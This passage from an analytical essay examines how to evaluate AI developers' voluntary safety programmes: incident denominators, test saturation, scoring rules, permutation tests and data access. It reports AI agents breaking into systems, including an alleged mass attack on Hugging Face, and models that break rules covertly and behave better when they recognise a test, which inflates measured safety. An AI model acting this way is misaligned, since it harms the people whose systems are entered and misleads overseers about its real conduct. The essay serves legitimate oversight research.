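Reported incidents have risen sixfold even though the risk per hour has halved. Dividing by agent-hours removes the part of the rise that comes from running more agents, but the rate is still up 50 percent because the company got better at finding its incidents. Similarly, a plant that starts reporting all its emissions looks dirtier in the TRI. Safety programmes often include better monitoring, so a successful one could easily make its members' figures worse in the first few years.

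Incident counts still need to be divided by usage, because use of these systems is growing so fast that almost any count will rise. Developers must know roughly how long their agents run, since they pay for the computing power, but they do not publish the figure. Without it, the 80 incidents could mean one per thousand hours of testing or one per ten million.

Agent-hours are also a crude measure, because an agent that sorts invoices has far fewer chances to do damage than one told to attack a practice network. The incidents in the complaint all happened during testing, so a developer could lower its count by testing less. Dividing by hours of testing, counted separately from hours of ordinary use, removes the incentive to test less. David and colleagues likewise counted only the time that a reactor was running.

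The number of incidents also depends on what the evaluator counts. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator would record one incident by counting victims, or about 700 by counting agents. Either method can be defended, but a company that can choose after the event has an incentive to pick the one that gives the smaller number.

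### Test results as a substitute for outcomes

Like near-miss counts, AI test results can change without any change in harm, and AI tests have other problems too. Test results are still an appealing substitute for incident records because serious incidents are rare and slow to come to light, while new results come out with every model and testers can ask each model the same questions.

Tests saturate when the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them. Even a perfect score on a safety test is compatible with many failures. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it refuses all of 300 dangerous requests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5 percent only when p is above about 1 percent. A perfect score on such a test therefore cannot exclude a failure rate of 1 percent, which would mean 1,000 failures a day if people sent the model 100,000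 such requests a day. A later model that fails a tenth as often would get the same perfect score.

Scoring rules can affect a test result more than the model being tested does. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ranged from 11.3 hours (about a day and a half of work) to more than 270 hours (nearly seven weeks), depending on how METR scored the runs.

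The time horizon measures ability, and a capable model isn't necessarily harmful, but safety frameworks often tie precautions to abilities. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, whether it had to provide them would depend on the scoring rule used.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test. In September 2025 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, published a study with OpenAI on training models not to act covertly, for example by breaking a rule and hiding it. The rate of covert actions in tests of OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But after the training, the models' step-by-step reasoning also mentioned more often that someone was probably testing them. The researchers found that models behaved better when they believed this than when they did not, and could not rule out that this explained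 part of the improvement.

The size of the problem is easy to see in a simple case. If a model misbehaves at rate q when it thinks the situation is real and never when it thinks it is a test, and it recognises a share a of the tests, the measured rate is

(1 − a) × q

If q is 10 percent, a model that recognises 40 percent of its tests will misbehave in 6 percent of them. If the next version recognises 70 percent, the measured rate falls to 3 percent, and the developer can report that it has halved misbehaviour, although users will see as much of it as before. American cities had cleaner air on the days when the monitors ran, but they needed a published schedule to identify those days, whereas a model can work out from the questions that it is being tested. A more capable model will probably be better at this, so the bias is likely to grow as models become more dangerous.

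## How an AI self-regulation programme could be evaluated

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: safeguards inside each company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and does not specify a common auditor or testing method.

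AI developers have no equivalent of INPO, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests something close to one, in which auditors and standards bodies could review developers' safety arguments through voluntary arrangements until governments act. Evaluators of the accord or of such a peer-review body would face the same choices, and would have to make most of them before the programme took effect.

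### What counts as joining

A scaling policy is a developer's plan for adding safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. The company described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if necessary. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

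Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied pledge to pause. Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models in only two situations. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have one can make a convincing case for its safety, and will then wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments".

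An evaluator who records membership as 1 or 0 would give Anthropic a 1 before and after it rewrote its policy, and would then estimate the average effect of two different programmes. The rewrite is also hard to classify as a weakening. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote, and they point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards.

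The old pledge may also have affected the data. If declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could force a costly pause, Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. Developers could therefore describe more models as dangerous after such a pledge disappears, even if the models are no more dangerous.

Compliance rates have a similar flaw. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had once finished its evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Its next policy extended the interval to six months because rushing makes tests worse, according to the company. That may be true, but an evaluator counting missed deadlines would record an improvement when the company had only loosened the rule.

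The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions since February. An evaluator could handle such changes by recording the dates of specific features, such as a pledge to pause or an outsider's right to publish, as well as membership. But a dozen companies are too few to estimate the effects of ten features separately, so the evaluator should choose two or three in advance.

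"Embedded evaluators", outside researchers who work inside a developer, need the same treatment. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access". The terms developers have since agreed to vary widely.

| Evaluator | Developer | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams; can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions |
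| SecureBio | Anthropic | Narrow reviews; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models subvert their controls |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests |

The Anthropic terms come from Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), and the other two from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. An evaluator who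 recorded only that both companies have embedded evaluators would miss most of what might matter.

### An outcome and a denominator

The outcome should be something the programme is meant to change. The accord's signatories are supposed to keep their models from hacking into systems or accessing them in unintended ways, so a suitable outcome is the number of times an agent enters a system without permission per million agent-hours, with testing and ordinary use counted separately. Each episode should count once, however many agents take part, and the numbers of agents and victims should be recorded beside it. The same outcome would be a poor test of Anthropic's policy, because the February rewrite removed the policy's references to cyber operations.

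An evaluator could estimate the share of incidents that a company detects by staging harmless violations without warning its monitoring team and counting how many the team reports. In the earlier invented example, the company reported 10 incidents in the first year and 60 in the second. Suppose an evaluator staged 50 violations each year and the company reported 10 of the first 50 and 30 of the second. Its detection rate would be 20 percent in the first year and 60 percent in the second, and the corrected totals would be

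10 / 0.20 = 50 and 60 / 0.60 = 100

Usage had grown from 1 million to 4 million agent-hours, so the corrected rate fell from 50 incidents per million hours to 25. The estimate is rough. Only 50 violations were staged, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 74 percent, rather than exactly 60, which puts the second year's total between about 80 and 130 incidents. The estimate also assumes that real violations are as easy to detect as staged ones, but an agent that tries to hide what it is doing may be much harder to catch.

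### A baseline from before the launch

The accord came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, much as INPO followed the accident at Three Mile Island. A baseline from the summer of 2026 would be unusually bad, so incidents would probably fall afterwards even if the accord had no effect. Developers were already changing their practices, too. The baseline should therefore cover at least the year before July.

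An evaluator could reconstruct a baseline from before the programme using stored transcripts of what the AI agents did. Running the same detection software over the old and new transcripts would keep the detection method constant, which isn't possible with lists of reported incidents. This works only if the companies have kept the transcripts. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical development work, but only once models can greatly speed up research. A new programme could require companies to keep a year's worth of transcripts before they join.

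METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closest to an existing baseline. The participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information on how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed companies rather than individual releases and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so a later round could show what had changed. But the report assesses risk and does not provide an incident rate, and the participants approved which private facts METR could disclose.

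### Twelve developers

Suppose there are 12 comparable developers, which is how many have scaling policies or similar frameworks. Ordinary standard errors are unreliable with so few. A permutation test avoids them by reassigning programme membership among the developers to calculate how likely a result at least as extreme as the observed one would be if the programme had no effect.

The evaluator calculates the change in each developer's incident rate and subtracts the non-members' average change from the members'. If six of the 12 developers joined, there are 924 possible groups of six. The evaluator recalculates the difference for each group as if its developers were the members. The p-value is the share of groups with a difference at least as favourable to the programme as the real one. If the real members have the most favourable difference, the p-value is 1/924, or about 0.001.

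| Developers that join | Possible groups of members | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 924 | 0.001 |
| 9 | 220 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 66 | 0.015 |
| 11 | 12 | 0.083 |
| 12 | 1 | No comparison |

If ten of 12 firms are members, the difference between members and non-members is significant at the 5 percent level only if the two non-members have one of the three worst combined records among the 66 possible pairs. With 11 members, it can never be significant at that level, even if the one non-member has by far the worst record. An outsider can therefore learn less from members' records as an association recruits more of the industry.

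The accord's six signatories all appear to be among the 12, which would give an even split, the best for this test. But the p-value of 0.001 assumes that every group of six was equally likely to join, when in fact the signatories chose to, and they include the largest American developers. If they joined because they had just had the worst summer for incidents, their incident rates would fall furthest as their luck returned to normal, and the test could give a p-value of 1/924 even if the accord did nothing. A small p-value would therefore show that membership and improvement went together, but not that the accord caused the improvement.

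A peer-review body could solve this even if all 12 developers joined. It could draw lots to choose six members for review in the first half of the year and review the others in the second half. Each of the 924 possible groups of six would then be equally likely, so the p-value would be valid.

The body would still have trouble detecting moderate effects. If a developer's incident rate typically doubles or halves between two periods for unrelated reasons, a trial with six developers in each group would usually detect only a reduction of about 70 percent or more. Members might also share what they learned from the first reviews, which would improve safety but shrink the difference between the groups.

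### A weighted comparison for one developer

If only one developer joins, a simple average of the others may be a poor comparison. Economists developed synthetic control for such cases, for instance to study California after its 1988 tobacco law. The evaluator builds a weighted average of non-members that matches the member's record before it joined, then compares the two afterwards:

effect = Y₁ − (w₂Y₂ + w₃Y₃ + …)

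Y₁ is the member's outcome, and Y₂, Y₃ and so on are the non-members' outcomes. None of the weights w is negative, and they add up to 1. In this invented example, each figure is the number of incidents per million agent-hours.

| | Early 2026 | Late 2026 | After joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Developer A | 50 | 36 | 33 |
| Developer B | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Two thirds A, one third B | 40 | 30 | 26 |

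The weighted average matches the member's incident rate exactly in both periods before it joined, so the estimated effect is 20 − 26, or six fewer incidents per million hours.

The method assumes that the weighted group would have continued to track the member without the programme, and a match over two periods is little evidence of this. A match over ten would be more convincing, but that much comparable data on frontier developers does not yet exist. The method also fails for a developer with an extreme record. If the member had started at 60, no weights could match it, because the highest non-member was at 50. This could easily happen with the developer that runs the most capable agents.

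To judge whether the effect could be due to chance, the evaluator applies the method to each non-member as if it had joined. With 11 non-members, the smallest possible p-value is again 1/12. The non-members would also have to supply incident data for a programme they had declined to join.

### Comparisons inside one company

A developer releases several models a year and runs agents for millions of hours, so comparisons within one company can use far more data than comparisons between companies. The simplest method is to compare the incident rates of models released before and after the company adopts new safeguards. This assumes that the rate would have stayed the same without the safeguards, which is unlikely because later models are usually more capable and do riskier work.

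A developer could separate the effects of the two changes by testing both models with both sets of safeguards. These invented figures are again in incidents per million agent-hours.

| | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 20 |
| New model | 90 | 45 |

Comparing releases would show a rise from 40 to 45 and make the safeguards look useless, even though they halve the rate for both models. However, running a more dangerous model with weaker safeguards is acceptable only in a sealed test, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

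A company could also apply a new monitoring system to a random half of its internal agent runs before using it everywhere. If the system halved the incident rate from 50 to 25 per million agent-hours, an evaluator would need about 940,000 agent-hours in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the reduction. A company running 4 million agent-hours a year would reach that total in about six months.

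This calculation treats incidents as independent, but about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The company would have to randomise whole groups of agents that can communicate and treat each group as one observation. It would also have to run each half without applying what it learned from the other.

Experiments like these estimate the effect of a safeguard, not of the programme. If a company would have installed the system anyway, the accord did not cause the system's effects. The evaluator would still need to compare how many members and non-members installed such systems, which is hard with only 12 developers. An experiment also can't capture company-wide changes, such as a board committee that makes managers more cautious.

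### Rules with a known starting date

A change whose timing developers did not choose can serve as a natural experiment, as the certification rule did for chemical plants. For AI developers, possible changes include laws as well as voluntary schemes.

| Change | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | From August 2025 | Most large Western developers signed; Meta refused |
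| Government vetting before release | Executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary; main controls due by 31 January 2027 |
| Embedded evaluators | October and November 2026 | Pilots under way |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Passed, not yet in force |
| Audits under Illinois's law | 2028 | Passed, not yet in force |

The EU's code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Comparing the signatories with Meta alone, which did not sign, would be close to the case of 11 members and one outsider. It would also measure only the effect of signing, because the Act applies to Meta too.

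Under the June executive order, the government can vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to Newsday (2026). In September, campaigners were still asking the White House to publish the framework behind it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Evaluators cannot estimate the effect of the vetting until they know what it involves and which models went through it.

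The effects of the accord will be hard to separate from those of New York's RAISE Act. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The RAISE Act takes effect between those dates. If large developers' incident rates fall during 2027, either could be the cause, just as the NRC's reforms might account for the improvement that INPO's supporters claimed.

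New York's law also cannot easily be evaluated by comparing the state with others, as economists usually do with state laws. They might compare factories in New York with factories in Ohio, but people in both states use the same AI models, and a developer that improves its safeguards will probably do so everywhere. Evaluators could instead compare companies just above and just below a size threshold, but there may be only one or two developers near any threshold.

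Illinois's audits are the best prospect on the list because they do not start until 2028, which leaves evaluators about a year to collect data before the audits begin. But the audits may never happen. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, describes a March proposal for federal rules that would override state AI laws. It was still a proposal when AGORA collected the document in July.

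### How long to wait

OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research lasts four months, and its pilot with Transluce lasts six weeks. At the invented rates used earlier, a company running 4 million agent-hours a year would have about 23 incidents in six weeks, or 12 if a programme halved the rate. An evaluator would miss that difference about half the time. The pilots may still uncover serious problems, but they are too short to show whether embedded evaluators reduce incidents.

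Incidents also take months to become known, so the evaluator should close each month's count only after a fixed delay. For the accord, the evaluator might leave out July 2026 to January 2027 as a transition, count incidents until January 2028, and close the final month's count a year later. The main result would arrive in early 2029.

That is a long time in AI, and by then developers may be running systems unlike those in the baseline. A shorter window would reduce this problem but would probably contain too few incidents. Publishing interim results each quarter, with the final date fixed in advance, seems the best compromise. The interim results would help people who need to act sooner, and the fixed date would prevent the association from stopping the study as soon as the figures looked good.

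### Who holds the data

The developers have the transcripts, incident records and agent-hour counts. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

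Under the terms Anthropic announced ten days later, it can't veto METR's reports but can remove information in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This is sensible, because a developer that hid an awkward figure would at least face a public complaint.

Publishing agent-hours, the denominator, could still be a problem because competitors could infer a good deal about a company's computing power from them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. An independent body could hold the hours and publish only an index of each company's incident rate, with the baseline year set to 100. Researchers could then compare members' changes with non-members' without competitors learning how many agents a company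 ran. An AI body could avoid the secrecy of INPO's plant ratings if its founding rules required publication.

The data holder should also not be one of the evaluators being studied. If the programme includes embedded evaluators, METR, which works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, would be judging its own effect as data holder. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a different conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. The Gujarat trial gives good reason to worry about auditors paid by the firms they audit.

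### A plan published in advance

An evaluator with 12 companies has many ways to get a favourable answer. Counting victims, agents or episodes gives three outcomes. With two possible baselines and two time windows, there are 12 analyses. If the programme had no effect and the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5 percent level is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46 percent

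The analyses would overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it would still be well above 5 percent.

Publishing the analysis plan before anyone has seen the results removes this freedom. The plan should name the 12 developers, set the date that fixes who counts as a member, and still count companies that later resign as members. It should define an incident, the baseline, the window and the test, and state the smallest reduction that would be worthwhile. It also needs a rule for companies that rewrite their policies partway through, since Anthropic's record suggests that at least one will.

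The plan should also say which results would count as failure. Otherwise, an association could treat a fall in incidents as proof that its programme works and a rise as proof that its members report more honestly. Either interpretation can be correct, so the plan has to include the staged violations from the start.

### Whether process audits are enough

Some people would object that most of this effort is misdirected, because the disasters that matter most have never happened and never will if an AI programme works. Even for nuclear reactors, it could take thousands of years to observe enough serious accidents to draw conclusions. On this view, auditors should check whether a developer's procedures are sound instead of waiting to count harms.

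Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for examining procedures because many risks depend as much on the controls around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every place it runs, as on the model itself. The problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in the model's development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it, but someone inside the company might have.

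I think process audits are needed, but auditors can check procedures for years without anyone learning whether the procedures reduce harm. Responsible Care certified companies through process audits, and researchers found no clear effect on emissions or accidents. Anthropic has promised a yearly outside review of its scaling policy, but the review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company could pass such a review every year even if its AI agents were breaking into more systems.

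Less serious failures are also common enough to count. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI. Evaluators could check whether developers with good audit results have fewer such incidents per agent-hour. If a peer-review body reviewed developers in random order, it could also check whether the reviews themselves reduce incidents.

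The weak point of such an evaluation is using these episodes to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. At American industrial sites, low injury rates did not predict fewer major accidents, and agents that rarely misbehave in testing might still fail badly in a rare situation. An evaluation of 12 developers cannot rule that out. An evaluator could at least record how far each episode got, including whether people or software stopped it and how many safeguards had already failed. A programme that reduced the number of minor intrusions but not the number that passed every safeguard would have done little to prevent the worst outcomes.
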